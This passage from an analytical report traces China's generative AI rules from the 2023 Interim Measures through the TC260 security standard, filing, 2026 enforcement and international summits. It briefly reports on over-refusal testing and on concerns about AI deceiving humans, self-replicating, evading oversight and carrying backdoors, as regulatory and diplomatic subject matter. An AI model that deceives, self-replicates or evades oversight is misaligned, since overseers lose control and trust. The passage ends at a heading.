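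Finally, a student in Shanghai uses ChatGPT. OpenAI did not accept registrations from mainland China, but Sun and Zeng describe how people followed online tutorials or bought foreign accounts, and how ChatGPT logins appeared on the shopping site Taobao soon after its release. They think the measures apply to any service that the mainland public can reach. This is debatable, because Article 20 refers to services that someone abroad *provides* into the mainland, and a company that turns Chinese users away can argue that it provides nothing there. The practical result may be the same. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies under Article 20 to take "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking it. Technologies aimed at users outside China are exempt, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort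 to Regulate Generative AI Measures*.

### Why the CAC regulated services

The CAC's mandate explains much of what it put in the draft. Sheehan describes control of online content as the agency's reason for existing, and Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told the DigiChina forum that it had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since it gained primary authority over the field in 2014. Chatbots were a new and prolific source of content that the existing censorship system could not handle. Triolo pointed out that keyword filtering does not work on a system that composes a new answer to each question, so the CAC had to push companies to shape the models themselves.

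Another ministry might have chosen to regulate something else. In 2021 an expert committee linked to the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI under which humans should keep control of AI systems. But that ministry did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis, and Sheehan considers it less suited to regulating online content.

Much of the regulatory machinery in the measures reflects the CAC's habit of reusing earlier tools. Sheehan compares the algorithm filing to scaffolding that the CAC could reuse for each new regulation, and Zou and Zhang find little in the measures' institutional design that is really new. But the limit to services offered "to the public" was a new choice in 2023. Sun and Zeng observe that the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply whether the customer is an individual, a business or the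 public at large. The CAC has used the limit again since, for instance in a December 2025 draft on AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users.

The hurry to respond to ChatGPT limited the CAC's alternatives and probably encouraged it to reuse what it already had. Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal for regulating frontier AI in early July, about six weeks after the CAC had approved its text, so the agency can hardly have considered and rejected that proposal. But it could have regulated models in some other way. Sun and Zeng noted in June that European legislators were working with a technical definition of "foundation models", while the Chinese draft defined generative AI by its function. Lack of time alone doesn't explain why the CAC preferred a functional definition.

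The China Project noticed that the planning commission and the science ministry, which wanted growth, appear above the industry and police ministries in the list of signatories, and it expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC. The final text gives this some support. It cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis and adds Articles 3, 5 and 6, which promise encouragement for innovation, shared computing power and public training data. The official answers to reporters begin with Xi Jinping's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value the development of artificial general intelligence and build an environment for innovation while guarding against risks.

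Still, the evidence for pressure from ministries is circumstantial. Sheehan explains that the CAC routinely brings in other bodies when it finalizes a draft, because their signatures build support within the bureaucracy and make enforcement easier. Three agencies had signed the deep synthesis rules and four the algorithm rules. Seven signed the generative AI rules, including planning, science and education bodies that had not signed the earlier ones, but nobody outside the government knows which of them asked for what. Companies were asking for the same things, and Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the firms whose comments appear to have influenced the revision. Some leading scholars agreed, including the jurist Wang Liming, who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind in the technology.

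This explanation cannot account for why the rules apply to services for the public, because the CAC had already made that choice in April, when it was acting alone. The ministries and companies may well have won the exemption and the softer duties, but the CAC's mandate remains the best explanation for the choice of what to regulate.

### Legal criticisms

The most contested provision is Article 9, which makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content". Chinese law had until then separated content producers, who are directly liable for illegal content, from technical service providers, who are liable only if they knew or should have known about it. Zou and Zhang call the Interim Measures the first Chinese regulation to treat AI service providers as content producers. Providers also keep the duties of a platform, and some Chinese scholars consider this double burden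 too heavy for a young industry. Sun and Zeng add that a chatbot's owner is less directly connected to the content than an ordinary producer is, because the user asks for it.

Zou and Zhang defend holding providers responsible for generated content, arguing that a provider trains and adjusts the model and so has a real part in its output, even if the user supplies the prompt. But they want "safe harbours" that would free a provider from liability under set conditions, as American copyright law does for internet companies that promptly remove infringing material after a valid complaint. They would also place more responsibility on users, who have duties under Article 4 but, in Zou and Zhang's reading, no direct liability. They want more protection for users too, because the measures give no appeal procedure to someone whom a provider wrongly cuts off.

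A related complaint is that the measures treat everyone in the supply chain alike. Toner had warned in April that the draft would make the company behind an API liable for everything, including problems caused by a client's decisions about its own app. The final text did not resolve this. Zou and Zhang propose different levels of duty that would give foundation model developers room to experiment and subject companies that build applications to closer scrutiny.

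Other critics thought the rules were unnecessary because existing ones could deal with the risks of generated content. Zou and Zhang reply that large language models had increased those risks far beyond what the drafters of the deep synthesis rules foresaw. They are more sympathetic to complaints about vagueness. The measures do not specify how much accuracy is enough, and they contain no rules on compensation for people harmed by an AI system or on who has to prove the damage. They are vague partly because they are interim. Chinese regulators often use interim measures to try out an approach before committing to a higher-level law, and leave the detail to technical standards.

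### The frontier proposal of the same month

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three main measures: experts would develop safety standards for frontier models, developers would register with and report to the government so that officials could anticipate new developments, and regulators would have powers to enforce the standards, possibly including licences to develop or release a model. The initial standards would require developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, base release decisions on the results, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

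Some of the frontier proposal resembles the algorithm filing and the security assessment. The Chinese government already had working procedures for both in August 2023, when the proposal was still only a paper. The CAC could have added a test for dangerous abilities to its assessment without creating a new institution, at least for models that reach the public.

The two approaches differ most in the harms they can deal with. Article 14 depends on the provider being able to find bad output, remove it and correct the model. This is reasonable for a slander or a banned slogan, because one answer usually does limited damage. Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with cases where correction comes too late. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that a model can spread quickly through open release or theft.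 Retraining by the developer would not change a stolen copy, for example. They therefore wanted oversight to begin during development, a stage that Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts.

The Chinese legal reformers Zou and Zhang want lighter duties for the developers of foundation models and more scrutiny of applications, because they are mainly concerned with harmful content and the growth of the industry. Anderljung and colleagues would instead put the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable foundation models, since a dangerous ability in the model can reappear in every application built on it.

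## October 2023 to 2026: the security standard and the filing system

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires some providers to carry out a security assessment but sets no criteria for passing it. On 11 October 2023, eight weeks after the measures took effect, TC260 published a draft standard that supplied them, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The draft required providers to check their services against every clause before applying to the CAC, and to submit the results and evidence with the application.

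TC260 turned the draft into a technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, described it as a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A draft national standard followed on 17 May 2024 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024). The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November (full English text in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026).

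The "T" in "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, it is a de facto requirement, because providers have to submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they go through the CAC's procedure. Many of those providers helped to write the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, alongside universities, the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

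### Thirty-one risks

All four versions use a list of 31 risks in five categories, and the wording hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The last row of this table, which is not in the standard, shows how many of the 31 risks concern catastrophic harm.

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
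| Discriminatory content | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
| Unreliability in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross factual errors, answers that are no help to the user |
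| Catastrophic harm | 0 | None |

Seventeen of the risks concern prohibited or discriminatory content, seven concern rights, five concern commerce and two concern reliability. Most of the first category repeats Article 4 of the Interim Measures almost word for word.

Some entries on the list come close to covering catastrophic risk. If a chatbot gave instructions for making a nerve agent, an assessor could probably fail the answer as "other content prohibited by laws" or as a danger to someone's health. But the assessor would be judging only the text of that answer. The list does not require anyone to find out whether a model gives a novice real help with a weapon, and it does not include loss of control.

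### The thresholds

The standard tests training data, the model's answers and its refusals. Its main measure is the "qualified rate", the share of a sample that contains none of the 31 risks. These are the figures in GB/T 45654-2025:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy information |
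| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, where used | At least 96% qualified |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% qualified |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords, with weekly updates | None |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% qualified |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% qualified |
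| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions from a separate bank of 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

Providers must update the question banks at least once a month. The phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" in the first row mainly covers the 29 risks in the first four categories, so an unhelpful web page does not count against its source.

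The minimum sizes show which topics the drafters cared about most. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 content risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The keyword library must have at least 200 entries for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each type of discrimination, but has no minimum for commerce, rights or reliability.

The bank of questions that a model must not refuse is meant to stop providers from passing by making their chatbots refuse anything sensitive. It must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. The model must therefore discuss Chinese politics, but its answers must still avoid the 31 risks. Researchers outside the system have since measured how Chinese models respond to such questions.

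The 90% threshold applies to what the model produces before any filter removes or replaces an answer. The public may therefore see fewer bad answers than the test result implies. A provider also can't pass simply by putting a keyword filter in front of a badly trained model.

Two companion standards of the same date cover training data and its labelling. AI Safety in China reports that the labelling standard requires at least 200 examples for each risk in the data used to fine-tune a model for safety. Safety examples must make up at least 3% of all labelled data, down from 30% in the draft. This is a large concession to developers who label data mostly to make their models more capable.

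### A worked example

Suppose a company has built a text-only chatbot on its own model, with 60 million documents of training data. Its staff run the tests and get these results:

| Test | Sample | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 documents | 132 contain a listed risk, so 96.7% qualify | At least 96% | Pass |
| Training data, by software | 6 million documents | 102,000 flagged, so 98.3% qualify | At least 98% | Pass |
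| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 84 bad answers, so 91.6% qualify | At least 90% | Pass |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 71 flagged, so 92.9% qualify | At least 90% | Pass |
| Must refuse | 300 questions | 287 refused, or 95.7% | At least 95% | Pass |
| Must not refuse | 300 questions | 18 refused, or 6% | No more than 5% | Fail |

The company fails on model output because the 2025 standard counts that item as compliant only if the service achieves every expected result. The chatbot is slightly too cautious and would pass if it answered three more of the ordinary questions. But the company has to loosen the model carefully, because the chatbot can answer at most two more of the questions it must refuse without dropping below 95% on that test.

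Under the February 2024 document, the company would have marked the failed clause "does not conform", explained why, and described how it planned to meet the requirement. It would have concluded overall that it partially met the requirements. The document doesn't specify whether a company in that position can still complete its filing, so the regulators decide.

A model can also do very badly on one risk and still pass, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum 50 on promoting terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that failed only those 25 would score 97.5%. This average would be a poor test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, because even one useful answer could be unacceptable.

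### What TC260 deleted

In the general provisions of the February 2024 document, TC260 included a sentence on "long-term risks". It told providers to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The October 2023 draft had no such sentence. China attended the Bletchley summit between the two versions, but nothing in the document connects the addition to the summit.

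The sentence was absent from the May 2024 draft and, as AI Safety in China noted, from the final standard. Removing it changed none of the tests, because the assessment covered chapters 5 to 8 of the earlier document and the sentence was in chapter 4. A provider had to "pay close attention" to these dangers, but it did not have to test for them or discuss them in its report. No threshold or question bank depended on the sentence.

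The reason for the deletion is unclear. The drafters may have removed the instruction only because a general call to pay attention fits badly in a national standard made of clauses that an assessor can check, though they could have replaced it with a test. Four months later, TC260 addressed the same dangers in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

The other passage TC260 deleted dealt with foundation models, and this one had practical consequences. The October 2023 draft barred providers from research and development on any foundation model that its developer had not filed with the regulator. Read literally, this would have stopped a Chinese start-up from even experimenting with an unfiled foreign model. The February 2024 document narrowed the rule, requiring only that services built on a third party's foundation model use a filed one. It also defined "foundation model" in terms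 close to Stanford's. In May 2024 TC260 removed both the rule and the definition.

| | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks such as deception and self-replication | No mention | One sentence, outside the assessed chapters | No mention | No mention |
| Filed foundation model | Required, even for research and development | Required for services built on a third party's model | No rule | No rule |
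| List of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Binding appendix | Appendix for reference | Appendix for reference |
| 90% pass rate for answers | Requirement | Requirement | Appendix for reference | Requirement |
| Minimum size of keyword library and question banks | Requirement | Recommendation | Appendix for reference | Appendix for reference |
| Accuracy of answers | No erroneous content | Measures to reduce errors | Measures to reduce errors | Measures to reduce errors |

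TC260 softened the accuracy duty, as the CAC had done in July 2023, and relaxed other clauses too. The October 2023 draft required providers to file again after an important model update, while later versions require only a new internal assessment. The February 2024 document banned training on information that China's cybersecurity laws block, but TC260 had removed that ban by May 2024. The February document also required providers to assess whether their chip supply was secure, a clause TC260 had dropped by the final version.

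The 2025 standard also adds a requirement that developers regularly check their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It extends content review to models that run offline on a phone or other device. Both appendices are labelled *ziliaoxing* (资料性), "informative", in the Chinese original, so most of the numbers are formally only guidance. The label matters less than it seems, because the binding 90% clause measures answers against the list of risks in the first appendix.

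### Filing, step by step

In addition to a good test report, a provider with its own model needs to complete a filing procedure for generative AI services. This procedure has developed since 2023 and is separate from the older algorithm filing. Officials and companies commonly call it "large model filing" (*da moxing bei'an*, 大模型备案).

The city of Guangzhou describes the procedure in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies:

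1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of its province and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It carries out its own assessment, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests on the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing.
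6. The CAC reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The documents include the security assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keyword list and test questions. The company also describes its training data and how its algorithm works. It has to supply two sets of test accounts, one with content moderation on and one with it off, so officials can test the model without moderation as well as the product the public will use.

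For a company that wants to open a chatbot to the public, the filing (*bei'an*, literally "making a record") works much like a licence. Under the Guangzhou procedure, officials can refuse a model before launch because of how it answers, whereas under the 2022 algorithm rules they could reject a filing only if papers were missing.

Registration (*dengji*, 登记) is for a company that has no model of its own and calls a filed one, usually through an API. The company does not have to submit a security assessment report, and it receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number. Under the CAC's notices, local cyberspace offices handle registration, but the Guangzhou guide describes a single review process for filing and registration, including the step in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces.

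The Guangzhou guide says that "large model filing" generally means filing a generative AI service before launch, and adds "large language model" in brackets. The nickname is understandable, because reviewers spend much of their time on the model, its training data and its unfiltered answers, and the filing number they issue is useful to every company that later builds on that model. The CAC's notices also refer to applications that call "filed models". But the duty to file depends on offering a service to the public, whatever the model's size.

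The registration system also preserves part of the foundation model rule that TC260 deleted. The 2025 standard does not forbid providers from building on an unfiled model, but only applications that call a filed model can take the lighter route. Other institutions have adopted the idea too. Staff and students at Peking University use a form, the *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), to record their large model projects, including the name and filing number of any foundation model they have fine-tuned. The form also has boxes for foreign and unfiled models, so the university evidently expects some projects to use them.

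### 1,245 services and 955 applications

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes the results every few months. According to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration by 31 October 2026. Most newcomers are now building on somebody else's model, with 224 applications registered in September and October compared with 133 services filed. Those two months account for nearly a quarter of all registrations and about a tenth of all filings.

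The new filings included three services that run on mobile phones and one that imitates a human personality. Every app has to display the name and number of the filed or registered model it uses, either prominently or on its product page.

These figures are a poor guide to how many advanced models China has, because they count services, and a specialised assistant for lawyers counts as much as DeepSeek's chatbot. They also don't include the number of applicants that failed. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official report that more than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier.

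### Enforcement in 2026

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes enforcement as intensifying during the year, mainly because of new rules on labelling AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors. The largest effort was a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps.

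The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, the impersonation of real people and harm to minors. The CAC's published examples included accounts that used swapped faces and cloned voices to pose as public figures, and websites whose AI characters produced sexual material. The campaign mostly put pressure on the platforms where such content spreads, but the CAC said the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had also tightened their review of training data and answers. The totals come from the CAC itself and measure how much content officials removed, not how much they missed or how well any model scored on TC260's tests.

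Cases that cite the Interim Measures by name are more informative. On 15 September the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). Eight involved problems such as weak passwords and leaked personal data, and two involved generative AI.

In one of the two, a company in Jiangsu ran a pair of websites as an "API relay station" (*API zhongzhuanzhan*, API中转站). They passed users' questions to several companies' large models and returned the answers. The company had not carried out a security assessment, which broke both the Interim Measures and the 2018 regulation on services that can influence public opinion. The local cyberspace office issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the people responsible. The office did not impose a fine, which is consistent with the July 2023 decision to drop fines from the measures.

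The other company, in Sichuan, offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program on WeChat. It had not added visible labels to its output or identifying data to its files, and it had not met the assessment requirement. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline under the deep synthesis rules, the labelling rules and the 2018 regulation. They did not cite the Interim Measures, even though the service generated content for the public. Officials can evidently choose among several overlapping sets of rules.

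The Jiangsu case helps clarify who is responsible when one company builds on another's model, a question the Interim Measures left open. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026), a commentary for companies, concludes that a business can't assume the model's developer carries all the legal duties. HexCode adds that the case does not prove that every product calling an API needs an assessment.

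That caution seems right, because the case is hard to reconcile with the registration system. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company that calls a filed model doesn't have to submit an assessment report, yet the Jiangsu company received a warning for not doing an assessment. Perhaps such companies must do the assessment but don't have to submit it. Or the relay sites may not have qualified for the lighter route, for instance because some of the models behind them were unfiled. The CAC's account does not identify the models.

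In both cases the companies had skipped a required step. Neither case involved a failed test or a dangerous ability. CSET's translators doubt that anyone can fully enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. An important update requires a new internal assessment, but to check each one, a regulator would have to repeat the tests on over a thousand services.

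### The other standards for large models

China also has national standards for measuring what a model can do, but they serve a different purpose from the security standard. They belong to a separate series, GB/T 45288 on "large-scale models", which came out two months earlier. *GB/T 45288.1-2025* sets general requirements, and *GB/T 45288.3-2025* grades the maturity of a supplier's service. Part 2, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), groups its tests under two headings, the ability to understand and the ability to generate.

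These standards are for people who build or buy models. In 2025 financial bodies in Chengdu and Chongqing used Part 2 as the basis for *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南*, a guide to help banks choose between language models. Its introduction describes a crowded market of uneven quality, in which some models give inaccurate or illogical answers. The Internet Society of China cites Parts 1 and 3 in its standard for government models, which public bodies can use to set requirements for suppliers. This fits the national plan for AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), whose aims include technical progress, business growth and industrial upgrading as well as the security of the industry.

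A high score under the GB/T 45288 series therefore benefits the developer and brings no extra duties. Under the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, evidence of unusual capability would have been a reason for closer scrutiny. China's filing procedure does not require a performance score. A model that writes excellent code is assessed against the same 31 risks, and needs the same 90% pass rate, as one that can barely write any.

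## November 2023 to 2024: China at the "frontier AI" summits

China's diplomats referred to "AI" rather than to the "generative AI services" of the Interim Measures or the "large models" of industrial policy. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), does not single out any class of model by its output, size or abilities.

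The word "frontier" did appear in English that day, with a different meaning. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls AI as a whole "a new frontier of human development". The ministry's English text of the Initiative, dated two days later, uses "a new area" instead in a nearly identical sentence.

Parts of the Initiative would suit a policy on frontier models. It calls for testing and assessment based on AI risk levels, and for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on "R&D entities" to ensure that AI always remains under human control, whereas the Interim Measures exempt research that does not reach the public. But the Initiative is not binding and does not explain how to tell high risk from low.

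Other parts of the Initiative are aimed at the United States, which had tightened controls on chip exports to China the day before Xi's speech. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It states that every country has an equal right to develop AI and supports discussions on an international AI institution within the United Nations. China sent the text to the Secretary-General. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the biological weapons convention among the related agenda items, though the Initiative does not mention biological weapons.

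### Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park on 1 November. The delegation promoted the Initiative and asked for developing countries to have more say. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* gives the subject of the meeting as "AI safety and international governance" and does not use the term "frontier AI". The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described the meeting as the first time countries had agreed on the need to examine the risks of frontier AI together.

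China nevertheless signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which centres on the British term. It associates particular safety risks with the "frontier" of AI, which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, that match or exceed the abilities of the day's most advanced models. It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had left out. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

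Chinese readers could follow the definition in Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明*, an article by the Shanghai news site The Paper. Its translation uses the usual *qianyan* for "frontier" and *jichu moxing* for "foundation model", but it differs from the English in three ways:

- "General-purpose AI" becomes *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which is also the usual Chinese for "artificial general intelligence". A reader could take the passage to be about a more distant technology.
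- The English text applies the comparison with today's most advanced models to general-purpose models, and mentions narrow AI in an aside. The Chinese sentence moves the comparison to the end, after narrow AI, so it is no longer clear that a general-purpose model has to meet it.
- According to the article, the declaration draws special attention to large language models from companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. The English text names no company and does not mention language models.

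The last of these could have left readers thinking that frontier AI was something foreign companies made. But the article didn't tone down the danger. It opened with the fear that powerful future models could threaten human existence, which is stronger than anything in the declaration.

Signing the declaration committed China to very little and required no change to the Interim Measures. The governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks and act on them "as appropriate", to build a shared scientific understanding, and to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. Each would develop its own risk-based policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration gives developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but sets no threshold or deadline and creates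 no body to check compliance.

On the second day, ten countries and the European Union reached a more practical agreement with leading AI companies to work together on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks (UK government, 2023). Neither China nor any Chinese company was part of it.

Western governments did not fully agree among themselves either. The Paper, drawing on American press reports, wrote that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was most interested in controlling the most powerful models, while Vice President Kamala Harris stressed the harm that AI was already doing. Harris's priorities were in some respects closer to the CAC's than Sunak's were.

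### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two main government statements, and China joined neither.

China could not join the Seoul Declaration because it came from a leaders' session. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley. The leaders' declaration also had attached to it a statement of intent on a network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments were setting up to study and test advanced models.

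China attended the ministers' meeting on the second day, and the UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes it among the governments. But MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreement, which 27 other countries and the EU supported.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific than the Bletchley text. It describes two kinds of severe risk from frontier models. The models could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or they could evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by replicating without human permission. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next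 summit, in France.

China's reasons for staying out can only be inferred from the text. The statement added work for governments, which were to help define thresholds, promote outside evaluation of frontier models and share test data through their safety institutes or similar bodies. China had no national AI safety institute at the time. The statement also built expressly on the first day's discussions, to which China had not been invited. The term "frontier AI" is an unlikely obstacle, because China had accepted it six months earlier, and the references to human rights were not new either.

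Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models, did sign the summit's third important text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories, all companies, promised to assess their frontier models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the French summit. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

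The UK government's release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on artificial general intelligence and aligning AI systems with human values. It also quotes two Chinese scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who both use the word "frontier".

The definition in the commitments could still matter for a Chinese signatory, because it covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company some months behind its American competitors could argue that it had no frontier model yet and therefore nothing to assess. Whether or not any company reasoned this way, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

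### Geneva

American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva on 14 May, a week before Seoul, for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. President Biden and Xi had agreed on such talks near San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments described the subject differently even before the meeting:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject announced beforehand | How the two governments understand and address the risks of "advanced AI systems" | "Technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern" |
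| Subject in the readout | "AI risk and safety" | Risks of AI technology, global governance and other issues |
| Preferred international approach | A global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |

The American entries come from White House statements of 13 May and 15 May; the second is *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). China's agenda is in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese readout. Neither country's readout uses "frontier AI", "generative AI" or "large model".

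An American official had told reporters that the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). China's version of the agenda added global governance, which opened the talks to who should write the rules and whether the United States could restrict China's access to technology. But a US official had said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to a Reuters report carried by CNBC Africa, *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The same official ruled out any cooperation on frontier research.

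The talks produced no agreement. In August 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that the Chinese readout promised a second round "at an appropriate time". Sullivan spoke of "another round of AI safety and risk talks", but it did not take place under Biden. At a meeting in Lima that November, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which did not require them to agree on what counts as an advanced model.

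### The United Nations

China and the United States found it easier to support each other's proposals in the UN General Assembly. On 21 March 2024 the assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, with China among the co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote.

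The titles reflect each side's preferred subject. The American resolution is mainly about the qualities AI systems should have, and the Chinese one about helping developing countries build and use AI. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither creates special duties for frontier models. This breadth helped both governments agree, but it also meant the resolutions did little about the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

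In September, China followed its resolution with an action plan on capacity-building, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced at the UN. Most of the plan concerns research cooperation, training and data for the Global South. Concordia AI noted that the plan also supports joint risk assessments and "global, interoperable" frameworks for assessing AI risk. China was evidently willing to discuss common tests of some kind in a forum where it was a full member.

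### Scientists and red lines

Chinese scientists went further than their government. Just before the Bletchley summit, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western researchers in calling advanced AI a threat to human survival. The Paper's article lists their demands, including compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, immediate shutdown procedures, and a rule that developers spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. It cites the *Financial Times* as suggesting that these proposals were an early sign of the position China might take. China adopted none of these three measures in its rules for 2024.

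Yao and Zhang were also among the conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Yao signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants drew up "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

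The Venice statement of September 2024 proposed a way to enforce such lines. Frontier AI developers would have to use evaluations and other evidence to show their own country's authorities that their models did not cross them. Governments would agree on how to coordinate in an emergency and help fund independent research on safety and verification. Concordia AI lists people from Zhipu, BAAI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory among the participants and signatories.

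These statements are good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists could agree on a detailed text about frontier AI. They are weaker evidence that governments could, because the scientists signed for themselves. In June 2026, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported a new declaration in the series, on AI-enabled attacks, which Yao and Zhang also signed.

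### The companies' pledge of December 2024

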